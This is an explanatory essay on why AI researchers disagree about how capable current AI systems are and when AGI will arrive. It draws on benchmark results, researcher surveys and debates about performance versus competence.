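# Why AI researchers disagree about how capable current systems are, and what this means for forecasting

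## What is a researcher judging when calling an AI system capable?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable the newest systems are and how soon we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They disagree even about the same system in the same week. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Both remarks appear in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

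Brockman and Walsh were judging different things, so their remarks do not quite contradict each other. Brockman was guessing how people will date the arrival of AGI when they look back in a few years, and he emphasized Astra's skill at using a computer to fill out forms and navigate web pages, often faster than any person. Walsh was talking about gaps in ability, since a system could fill out forms at superhuman speed and still fail at something a child finds easy. Readers should therefore establish what each man was judging before asking who is right. Forecasters face the same problem, because two experts who seem to disagree may have seen different facts or judged the same facts by different standards. It is also unclear how much either remark helps in forecasting a date.

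### The systems and the vocabulary

Astra is built on a large language model, a neural network that its developers trained to predict the next word in text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that this skill is special because predicting words well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, and a model with this knowledge can attempt tasks nobody trained it on (described in Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*).

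A language model on its own only returns text. It becomes an agent when software, called a harness, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. The harness can also supply tools, a memory and repeated attempts.

A system's score can depend heavily on its harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills in unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for Astra on the day of its release: 99.9% with a harness that draws on OpenAI's own software, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. The model was the same in both tests, and The Next Web (2026) attributes the gap to the harness. Both scores are correct, so "capability"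 is clear only when it means what a system can do under stated conditions, including its tools, instructions and computing budget.

Researchers can also score an agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model has a time horizon of two hours at a 50% success rate, it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

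In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), David Rein of the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research gave a common warning about all such scores. He said the benchmark results that developers publish are reasonable for comparing models but provide little information about what the models can do in the real world. Partly for this reason, researchers also rely on impressions, which are overall judgements of how capable a system is, or how fast the field is moving, made without a fixed measuring procedure. Brockman and Walsh were both giving impressions, though Brockman could also point to a benchmark.

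A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a named level of capability, given as a single date or a probability distribution over dates. That level is often AGI, which has no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Elsewhere OpenAI has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that neither definition is adequate. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation, and "smarter" does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

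Other people draw the line in different places. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from the level of intelligence. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow and the first large language models general though barely articulate, so in his view AGI arrived some years ago. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would reason better after reading far less. Today's models fall short by that standard because they are trained on most of the Internet. The two could agree on every fact about Astra and still reach opposite conclusions about it.

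### What "impressive" runs together

Someone who calls a system impressive may be judging how capable it is now, how fast such systems are improving, how far it remains from some goal, or how much it exceeds the speaker's expectations. People switch between these without noticing.

People who have used the same model disagree about its level of capability, even though level sounds like the simplest thing to judge. In late November 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's researcher Noam Brown called it amazing and wrote that it surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. The team at Every, a company that tried the model on its own coding, writing and design work, called it "not a great model", and nobody there who tried it switched back to it. Mowshowitz collects these and many other verdicts in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks the model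 solves extremely hard problems and then has trouble working out what the user wanted, a kind of unevenness called jaggedness. If he is right, a mathematician with a proof to finish and an editor with a draft to fix will report different levels, and both reports will be accurate.

A single piece of work can meet one standard of capability and fall short of another. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 to find an open empirical question in his field and write the paper. The model estimated, among other things, that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than what he expects from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and cut nothing, and he did not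 think it was publishable as it stood. No human had fully checked the results. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, his essay on One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work done on a computer, and says we are "almost" there.

Judging the rate of progress requires at least two observations over time and a scale to compare them on. The choice of scale can decide whether a researcher sees a leap or no change, as it did in September 2026. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, saw "a meaningful step change" in the first Astra, based on how it handled new environments. But Astra scored exactly the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

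Judging a system's distance from a goal also requires a picture of the goal and of what lies in between. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, illustrates this well because he concedes so much about level. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system "pretty impressive" and, going by multiple reports, a genuine advance, but no proof of AGI. He suspected that it would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. A few days later, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he compared Astra with a ten-point definition of AGI and found that it met one or two of the points.

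The same thing happened on a larger scale in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as code for Lean, software that checks mathematical arguments step by step. A day later, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof, which left little room for doubt that the result was real. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) quotes their statement. *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (NDTV, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20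 hours of practice, and no robot that came close to an eight-year-old. LeCun did not dispute the proof, but judged AI by what it still could not do in the physical world.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AGI would not have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it for months. Alpöge divides the credit differently, saying that he steered the work towards the right approach and that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Outsiders cannot easily determine how much each contributed, and Alpöge's announcement did not state which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

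Unlike the other criteria, surprise depends as much on the speaker's past beliefs as on the system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus from just before the announcement. It put a proof at around 2035, down from the 2040s in July. (He adds that many forecasters there rarely revise their numbers, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier.) In November, someone who held that forecast had much more reason to be stunned than someone who had expected a proof in 2027, though both were looking at the same proof. Surprise is still useful evidence, since forecasters whose expectations have failed badly ought to revise them, but a listener can learn very little about the system from it without knowing what the speaker expected.

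### A fast boat on a wide ocean

Suppose two researchers watch a model prepare company accounts. They agree that it can now do, unaided, work that takes an accountant a full day, and that a year ago it could manage only an hour's worth. One thinks the job consists mostly of day-long tasks like this and expects the model to be able to do all of it soon. The other thinks the job is largely remembering a client's history and noticing what nobody mentioned, neither of which was tested. Although they agree on how capable the model is at the tested work and how fast it is improving, their forecasts of when a machine will do the accountant's job could easily differ by ten years.

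In the months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, some critics were saying that AI had stalled, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was saying that AGI might come by 2026 or 2027. Steve Newman responded to this debate in an essay for Second Thoughts, *AI is Racing Forward*. He thought both sides had reduced the matter to speed, as if AI had to be either a speedboat crossing a lake or a rowboat with a tired rower. He compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, because it is moving fast but still has a long way to go.

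He thinks the ocean is wide because people test AI on tasks that are easy to test. These tasks need little outside context and have clear right answers, and they are also the easiest to train a model on. He imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It has never faced an opponent or played alongside a teammate, but its wins make it seem about to sweep the Games.

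Newman's list of things AI could not do is now two years old, and it had problems even when it was new. It included troubleshooting an underperforming team and managing a room full of third-graders. A reader commented on the essay that several of these tasks were matters of access, and that a model given the team's email and chat history might do as well as an average manager. The objection is fair, and it makes the distance to AGI harder to judge. A gap that closes when someone grants a permission is much smaller than one that requires a new training method, but the two can look alike from outside. Newman grants that none of this proves AGI is far off, but his argument is still enough to show that the speed of progress is no evidence of how far there is to go.

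### From observation to date

In a prediction that Newman quotes, Amodei said that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you come to think that AI will get there by 2026 or 2027, perhaps with a mild delay. He supported this by adding that truly convincing reasons why it would not happen in the next few years were running out. When spelled out, his inference from the rate of progress to a date has five steps, and people can disagree at each.

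1. **Observe some systems.** Researchers use different models, with different harnesses, on different work. Some have early access and others read about the results.
2. **Form an impression.** Here they decide what to weigh. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a botched draft can both come from the same family of models, and nothing in the observations fixes how much each should count.
3. **Judge the distance left.** This depends on which goal the researcher has in mind, and on how many obstacles the researcher thinks are still out of sight. Amodei took a shortage of visible obstacles as a sign of nearness. Newman's robot athlete is an argument against doing that.
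4. **Assume a rate.** The past rate depends on the scale, as Astra's two September results show. The future rate is a further guess, because progress may slow down, or may speed up if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.
5. **State a date.** Even people who agree on everything so far can report it differently, one giving the year they think most likely and another the earliest year they would not rule out. How strongly the date reacts to small changes in distance and rate is a matter of arithmetic.

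Surprise can influence any of these steps, though it is not a step itself. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders on a prediction market raised the chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check.) Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but still called the jump an overreaction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, drew a much broader conclusion from the proof. He expects its methods to carry over to anything with a definite test, including improving AI. That is a claim about how fast AI will progress, and someone can be as astonished by the proof as he was without accepting that claim.

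A survey that asks researchers only for a date doesn't record the reasoning behind it. In late 2024, a critic who believed AI progress had stalled and Newman, who believed it was rapid, would both have said AGI was a long way off. News of rapid progress should have led the critic to revise that forecast substantially. Newman already expected rapid progress, so the news gave him reason to change his date only where a model did something he had thought would require a new breakthrough.

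## How far apart are researchers' judgements, and who holds which?

A few surveys have asked researchers to assess current systems rather than forecast dates. In the most detailed, Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from November 2024 to January 2025. About 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models are intelligent (*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025).

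Respondents had four answers to choose from, none of them neutral. About 3% strongly agreed, 27% agreed, 40% disagreed and 31% strongly disagreed. Højer and colleagues also asked them which people, animals and machines on a list they would call intelligent. More respondents chose ants than chatbots such as ChatGPT, and more chose chatbots than amoebas.

In that ranking, respondents chose autonomous agents slightly less often than chatbots, although an agent is a language model with a harness and can do more. This suggests that some respondents were not judging capability. Perhaps the agents of 2024 were clumsy enough that fewer people chose them, but a researcher can also think a system is very capable and still refuse to call it intelligent. One respondent commented that language models have broader knowledge and better language comprehension than any earlier system, but objected to the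 yes-or-no question because no threshold separates "intelligent" from "unintelligent".

### Shared criteria, divided verdicts

The respondents largely agreed about what intelligence consists of, and then split almost evenly on whether current systems lack each of its main ingredients. Højer and colleagues drew up ten criteria, starting from a published collection of 72 definitions, and explained each in a line. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence", and later ticked the ones that current systems lack. Seven of the ten give the picture:

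| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Reasoning (logical inference) | 83% | 59% |
| Adaptability (handling new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Embodiment (being situated in a physical environment) | 23% | 53% |

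More than 80% of respondents ticked each of the top three, and these choices did not differ significantly by occupation, career stage or field. Respondents were more divided over whether current systems lack these three, with a little over half saying so for each one. The second column probably understates their doubts, because some respondents may have left a box empty when they were unsure. For example, nearly half left the embodiment box empty, even though ChatGPT has no body.

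The agreement in the first column is also weaker than it looks, because "reasoning" can mean a plausible chain of steps or a proof. In a separate survey, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked researchers which properties a process needs to count as reasoning. About 57% said it must involve several steps, but only 37% said its results must be guaranteed correct. Researchers who disagree about that last requirement could give the same answer in Højer's survey and still disagree about whether current chatbots reason.

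Researchers may also misjudge what their colleagues think. On the project's web page, *Perspectives on Intelligence*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues worried that authors change how they write papers because they misjudge what most researchers believe. In the survey, about 45% thought more of their peers would agree with their notion of intelligence than disagree, 35% were unsure, and 20% believed they were in the minority. And 62% said no existing test measures intelligence adequately, so they have no accepted way to find out whose judgement is right.

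It is hard to tell whether opinion has moved. In 2022, the NLP Community Metasurvey collected 327 responses from people in natural language processing (NLP), the field concerned with getting computers to handle human language. They split evenly on whether generative models that learn only from text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Højer and colleagues, who report this result, ran their own survey two years later. Only 36% of their respondents listed understanding among the things current systems lack, and they took the difference as a sign of change. But the surveys are too different to support much of a comparison. People had to take a side on understanding in 2022, whereas in the later survey they could leave a box unticked. The later sample also included neuroscientists and philosophers.

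### Who answered, and about which systems

Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through Bluesky, LinkedIn, their own research networks, and mailing lists in machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and cognitive science. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated. Of those who finished, 240 worked or studied in academia and 59 worked in industry, with some in both, and most had jobs in north-western Europe or North America. Another 86 people started but did not finish, many stopping right after they gave their background details. Højer's team thinks this shows how hard researchers find it to specify what they mean by intelligence, but people abandon online surveys for many reasons.

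Heinrich's invitation to the survey, *What do we even mean by 'intelligence'*, gave Claude and ChatGPT as examples of current systems, which in late 2024 meant versions almost two years older than the first Astra. A researcher who said then that current systems were not intelligent might answer differently today. But Højer and colleagues also asked whether future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent, and 60% said no to that too. That answer is harder to dismiss as out of date, since Astra is the kind of future system the question was about.

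### Doubts about the method

In an AAAI survey with 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would lead to AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. AAAI ran the survey for a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025.

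Most of these researchers thought that something more than scaling up current approaches was needed to produce AGI, but they were not asked how long it would take to find. Someone who expected a new training method to produce AGI by 2030 would also have answered "unlikely", so the figure does not mean that AGI is far off, although people often quote it as if it did.

Some respondents thought the missing part might be symbolic techniques, in which a program works with explicit facts and rules instead of patterns learned from data. When AAAI asked what share of the techniques behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, about 62% said at least half. According to The Decoder's summary, the panel said that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously, and lack a person's structured memory of past events.

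All these percentages may be skewed because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, the study of systems that perceive and act in the physical world, and 75% of those agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Among Højer's respondents, who all got the same list of criteria, 23% considered embodiment relevant to intelligence. The two questions differ, but some of that gap surely comes from enthusiasts opting in. If the questions on AGI worked the same way, the 76% describes people with a particular interest in AGI, who could be more or less sceptical than the rest.

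Of those who answered, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI capabilities matches reality. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of AAAI's report, concludes that they found the perception overblown. A researcher who thought the public was underrating AI would also have disagreed, but the other answers favour AAAI's reading, since 74% said that hype was driving the directions of research and 78% wanted a community effort to fact-check claims about AI.

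### Positions at the end of 2026

The public statements of autumn 2026 are much newer than these surveys, but they come from people who chose to speak. We can therefore use them to identify which positions exist, but not to estimate how many researchers hold each one.

Several prominent people say that AGI is here or very close. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought it reasonable in September to speak of an AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. In November, after the Riemann proof, Elon Musk said that superintelligence had arrived. Ethan Mollick, an academic, says AGI is "almost" here. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google has believed the longest that AGI is already here, and thinks it arrived with models that now look primitive.

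He made that case in the magazine *Noema* in October 2023 with Peter Norvig, a former Google director of research who had moved to Stanford. They argued that the models of the day had crossed a threshold because they performed competently on tasks nobody had trained them for. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and predicted that people would one day look back on the models in the same way. Brockman's remark about Astra also predicts how people will use a word years or decades from now, which makes it hard to test.

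Marcus (2023) replied to the *Noema* essay in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, written with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. They called the essay an "epic act of goal-post shifting". They pointed out that the models could not multiply five-digit numbers or reliably follow the rules of chess, and that the models made things up when writing a biography. They also disputed the claim that the most important parts of AGI already existed. They argued that nobody can know the route to AGI until someone has reached it.

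The argument that nobody knows the route to AGI is a good one, but it also means that nobody knows whether the route leads through a new kind of system. This weakens Marcus and Davis's claim that AGI was likely still "at least a few paradigm shifts away". They did present that claim as a probability and gave reasons for it, mainly that language models were weak at planning and at maintaining a consistent model of the world. By September 2026 Marcus was calling Astra a genuine advance and basing his case on open-ended work in the real world. His examples had changed but his conclusion had not, which is consistent with stubbornness but also with his being right under a demanding definition of AGI.

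Yann LeCun's reply to the Riemann proof, which pointed to the cars and robots that are still missing, belongs near this end of the range. The embodied AI chapter in AAAI's report gives an argument that would explain why such failures matter so much. Text contains a great deal of explicit information about the world, but it leaves out the mundane knowledge that writers assume everybody shares. A system that only reads or watches also cannot learn how its own actions change things. On this view, proving theorems and driving a car are different kinds of achievement, and proving more theorems will not produce a system that can drive. The chapter still finds no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied systems at human level, and says researchers may already have some or most of the building blocks.

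Fewer of the quotable remarks come from people in the middle, who see fast progress and a long way still to go. Steve Newman's 2024 essay, which uses the image of a speedboat on the Pacific, still states this view clearly. Greg Kamradt has praised Astra, and Toby Walsh is confident that it has gaps a child would not have. Both remarks fit this view, but neither indicates how far there is still to go.

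Researchers' views range from thinking AGI has already been achieved to thinking it needs inventions that nobody has made. This range cannot be expressed as a number of years, because Marcus and Davis gave no date for their paradigm shifts. Surveys that ask for dates do produce such a number, but they combine answers based on different definitions and assumptions about speed.

### Does experience make researchers sceptical?

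Højer and colleagues looked for characteristics associated with a favourable or unfavourable judgement of current systems. They measured each association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a characteristic is unrelated to the answer and 1 when the two match perfectly. Their significant results lie between 0.16 and 0.27, so people with the same job still disagree a great deal.

Seniority had the weakest connection, at 0.164. About 77% of senior researchers would not call current systems intelligent, while about 56% of students and 48% of postdocs would. Those last two shares are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 29%. If everyone else answered as the seniors did, students and postdocs together made up only about a fifth of the sample, which is possible but seems low for a survey circulated on academic mailing lists. The paper gives no headcounts by career stage, and its appendix shows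 the groups only as flow diagrams, so the student and postdoc percentages may be based on few people or even be wrong. A difference this strong would also appear by chance about once in thirty tries, and Højer's team compared the respondents in several ways, which makes a chance result more likely.

If the difference is real, researchers who remember earlier bursts of hype, and the loss of funding that followed, may have learned something that students have not had the chance to learn. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter by roboticist and panel chair Rodney Brooks, describes people who have worked in AI for decades and now see newcomers making public claims that don't match reality.

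Older researchers may also be cautious out of habit. The ethics chapter of AAAI's report says that the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and that its members learned to be careful and to avoid speculating about the future. As an example of what such caution can miss, it says that by 2025 developers were guiding a leading system's behaviour with instructions in plain English, an idea most AI researchers would have laughed at even five years earlier. Both experience and habit would make older researchers more sceptical, so a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations.

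To learn whether individuals grow more sceptical as they age or whether each generation keeps the views it started with, someone would have to survey the same people again. Højer and colleagues do offer one hint. Senior researchers were less willing to call today's chatbots "intelligent", but the differences between career stages were no longer significant when the question was about future systems based on similar technology.

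### Do people who know the hard problems expect less?

The differences between fields were larger, with a V of 0.270. Computational linguists were the most sceptical, and about 86% of them did not accept that current systems are intelligent, compared with 73% of people who gave their field as AI. About 45% of cognitive scientists and about 45% of computational social scientists agreed that current systems are intelligent. Human-computer interaction was the only field where a majority agreed (60%), but it had just eight respondents.

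The differences between fields would be only partly explained by people being harder to impress when they know a subject's unsolved problems. This fits the computational linguists, whose field has published many studies of how language models rely on surface patterns in text. It fits the cognitive scientists much less well, because they study the unsolved problems of intelligence and were among the least sceptical. Familiarity with the models' failures may be what matters, or linguists may be sceptical because they have something to lose when a general-purpose model does their field's work. Højer and colleagues did not measure familiarity, and their results are compatible with both explanations.

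Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how well people knew concepts from AI safety research. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. One concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. People who knew this idea better were less inclined to think that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and it concerns a belief about risk rather than about how capable current systems are.

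Field's survey also covered capability. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57 and academics 2.40. This gap doesn't show that reading safety research makes people expect more from current methods. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and people who consider AGI unrealistic are unlikely to apply for a fellowship on making it safe. The group was also very small, probably seven people, since the averages Field gives for it are all exact sevenths.

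Field then ran an experiment, which none of the other surveys did. Respondents rated nine statements, read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, including an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which presents a vivid near-future scenario for AI. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention AGI. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have changed opinions more than the news article did. Opinions hardly changed, and Field found no clear difference between the texts' effects.

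This is weak evidence against the explanation Field leans towards, that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and five minutes with an excerpt is a poor substitute for years in a field, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, the correlation between familiarity and belief is what we would see if people first became worried and then read up on the subject.

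### Goals, employers and the choice of a career

Researchers who want to build intelligent machines are more likely to think that such machines already exist. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 16.2% of respondents gave building them as one of their research goals, and this group was more likely to call both current systems (V = 0.208) and future ones (V = 0.216) intelligent. Respondents who study or criticize the interaction between technology and society were more likely to disagree strongly (V = 0.248 for current systems). Most respondents had other aims, chiefly to add to scientific knowledge or to make something useful.

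A researcher's goal is different from their field, as the scepticism among people who work in "AI" shows. People also choose their goals based on what they believe. A student who finds language models astonishing has a reason to build them, while one who finds them overrated has a reason to write about the damage that overrated technology does. Both will then work among colleagues who agree with them. But people could also come to believe in whatever they have decided to work on. Højer's team asked about goals and beliefs at the same time, so their figures show a correlation but can't establish which influences the other.

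The same problem arises with employers, more sharply because money is involved. Brockman, Amodei and Noam Brown all work for companies that gain when investors and customers think AGI is near, which is a good reason for caution about what they say. But the surveys don't support the broader claim that industry researchers are more impressed than academics. In Field's survey, industry respondents were if anything slightly less confident than academics that existing paradigms can produce AGI (2.29 against 2.40), though only about fourteen people from industry answered, and "industry" covers any company that employs machine learning engineers. None of these surveys reports separate results for staff at the few companies that train the largest models.

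Pay does not fully explain individual cases either. Norvig was at Stanford when he declared that AGI had arrived, and Mollick is a professor. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and helped coin the term AGI, had the same employer as Agüera y Arcas in 2023. Marcus and Davis report that when they asked Legg whether he accepted his colleague's argument, he replied that it lowered the bar. Critics have incentives too, since someone who has spent years publicly predicting that a method will fail loses face if it succeeds.

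Apart from money, people at these companies differ from outsiders in that they often see models first, and many of them took the job because they already expected AI to go far. To separate the three influences, a researcher would need the same people's judgements from before, during and after their employment, ideally with a record of which models they had used. Without that, the influences can be impossible to separate even in a single case, such as Levent Alpöge's generous account of Claude's share in the Riemann proof. Anthropic, which sells Claude, pays his salary, but he is also the person who worked with Claude on the proof, so discounting his account because of his employer would mean discounting the witness closest to the work.

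## Why do researchers who see the same results draw different conclusions?

Two researchers can accept every number in a test report and still disagree about how capable the system is. The numbers record how the system did on one occasion. To infer what it is able to do, the researchers have to assume something about why it succeeded or failed.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, from competence, what that person is able to do. A pianist with a bandaged finger performs badly but still knows the piece. Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). A system can pass a test by using a shortcut, without the ability the test is meant to measure, or it can have that ability and fail for an unrelated reason.

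The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2023) gives an example of a shortcut in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* A system successfully identified malignant tumours in photographs of skin, but one of its important cues was a ruler, because photographs of malignant tumours tended to include one and the others didn't. The system's score was accurate for that set of photographs, but a clinic that didn't include rulers in its photographs could not have relied on it.

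Image-recognition systems fail in a misleading way when they confidently label meaningless patterns as everyday objects. The systems had to choose from a fixed list of labels, so they couldn't answer that a pattern only looked a bit like an armadillo. When Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and asked them to guess the machine's label, the participants guessed correctly more often than chance. Some of the strangeness of these errors therefore came from the fixed list, and the errors don't prove that the systems see nothing the way people do.

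Firestone recommends putting people and machines under the same constraints before comparing them. This is sensible, but researchers often disagree about which constraints matter. Someone who thinks highly of a system will look for obstacles when it fails, and someone who doesn't will look for shortcuts when it succeeds. Both are reasonable, but if a researcher only ever looks for one of them, no result can count against what they already believe.

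### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. He reasoned that developers can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough training data or building in the knowledge themselves. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. By this definition, a person who plays decent chess after fifty games shows more intelligence than a program that needs fifty million games to play equally well.

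Researchers who accept Chollet's definition can still disagree about what a high score shows. Suppose a model does very well on a difficult physics exam, and two researchers want to know whether it can handle physics that is unlike anything in its training. Both start at 50%. Both think that a model with this ability would do so well nine times out of ten. The first researcher believes the questions are new, so a model without the ability would do this well only one time in ten. The second suspects that the developers trained the model on thousands of similar questions, so a model without the ability would do this well eight times in ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives:

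- First researcher: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%
- Second researcher: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

The exam score is strong evidence to the first researcher and almost none to the second, even though they started with the same belief and saw the same score. They could settle most of their disagreement by inspecting the training data, but developers often keep it secret. OpenAI, for example, declined to describe the data it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023.

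I think the best objection to Chollet is that skill may be enough to make AI useful. A company that wants its tax returns done correctly has no reason to care how many examples the model needed. If developers can afford to train models on every valuable task, AI could transform most office work even if it still needs many examples to learn each task.

### What an exam measures in a machine

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored highly on the Uniform Bar Exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. When a person passes, employers expect them to have many abilities the exam doesn't test, such as following a client's rambling story and noticing when a document is missing. This is reasonable because people who can pass usually have these abilities too. Researchers can't assume the same of a language model, so they have to test each ability separately.

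Mitchell's first reason for caution is contamination, which happens when test questions appear in the training data. OpenAI had searched for questions that matched its training text, but that method misses near-copies. GPT-4's training data ended in 2021, and on one coding benchmark it did much better on problems published before 2021 than on later ones, as we would expect if it had seen the older problems.

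Models can also fail when someone changes the wording. A business school professor had given ChatGPT an A+ for its answer to an exam question. Mitchell wrote a new question that tested the same concept, and ChatGPT's answer was incoherent. She also varied a physical reasoning test that Microsoft researchers had offered as evidence of general intelligence in GPT-4, and the model failed badly on her version.

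In one study that Mitchell describes, GPT-4 solved nearly all of 40 false-belief puzzles, which psychologists use to test whether children understand what other people think. In one puzzle, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to work out what Sam believes is inside. The researcher concluded that GPT-4 understood other minds. Other researchers then varied the puzzles systematically and concluded that the models were relying on "shallow heuristics". Mitchell wants such follow-ups to become routine and cites the psychologist Michael Frank, who suggests testing models much as psychologists test children, with several versions of each question.

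Mitchell's argument is convincing, but her two tests are anecdotes, and her evidence is about models from early 2023. Simple contamination can't explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no proof on the Internet for a model to memorise.

Some defenders of the models reply that sceptics hold machines to a standard that people fail too. Eric Mazur, a physicist at Harvard, found that students who could solve standard textbook problems often gave wrong answers to simple conceptual questions about the same physics. Many of those students didn't understand physics either, by the test that Mitchell applied to ChatGPT.

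This reply is right that a single failure on a reworded question doesn't prove that a system lacks understanding. But it doesn't show that a bar exam result is as informative about a model as about a person. Employers know from long experience what mistakes law graduates tend to make. A model may fail just as often, but in places where an employer used to graduates won't be looking.

Informal conversation is even harder to interpret than an exam, because the person asking the questions influences the answers. In *Large Language Models and the Reverse Turing Test* (2023), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compared published interviews with language models that had led to very different conclusions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas had a subtle conversation about what characters in a story knew and felt, and he was impressed. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked a model when the Golden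 Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. The model gave a date, and he concluded that it was clueless.

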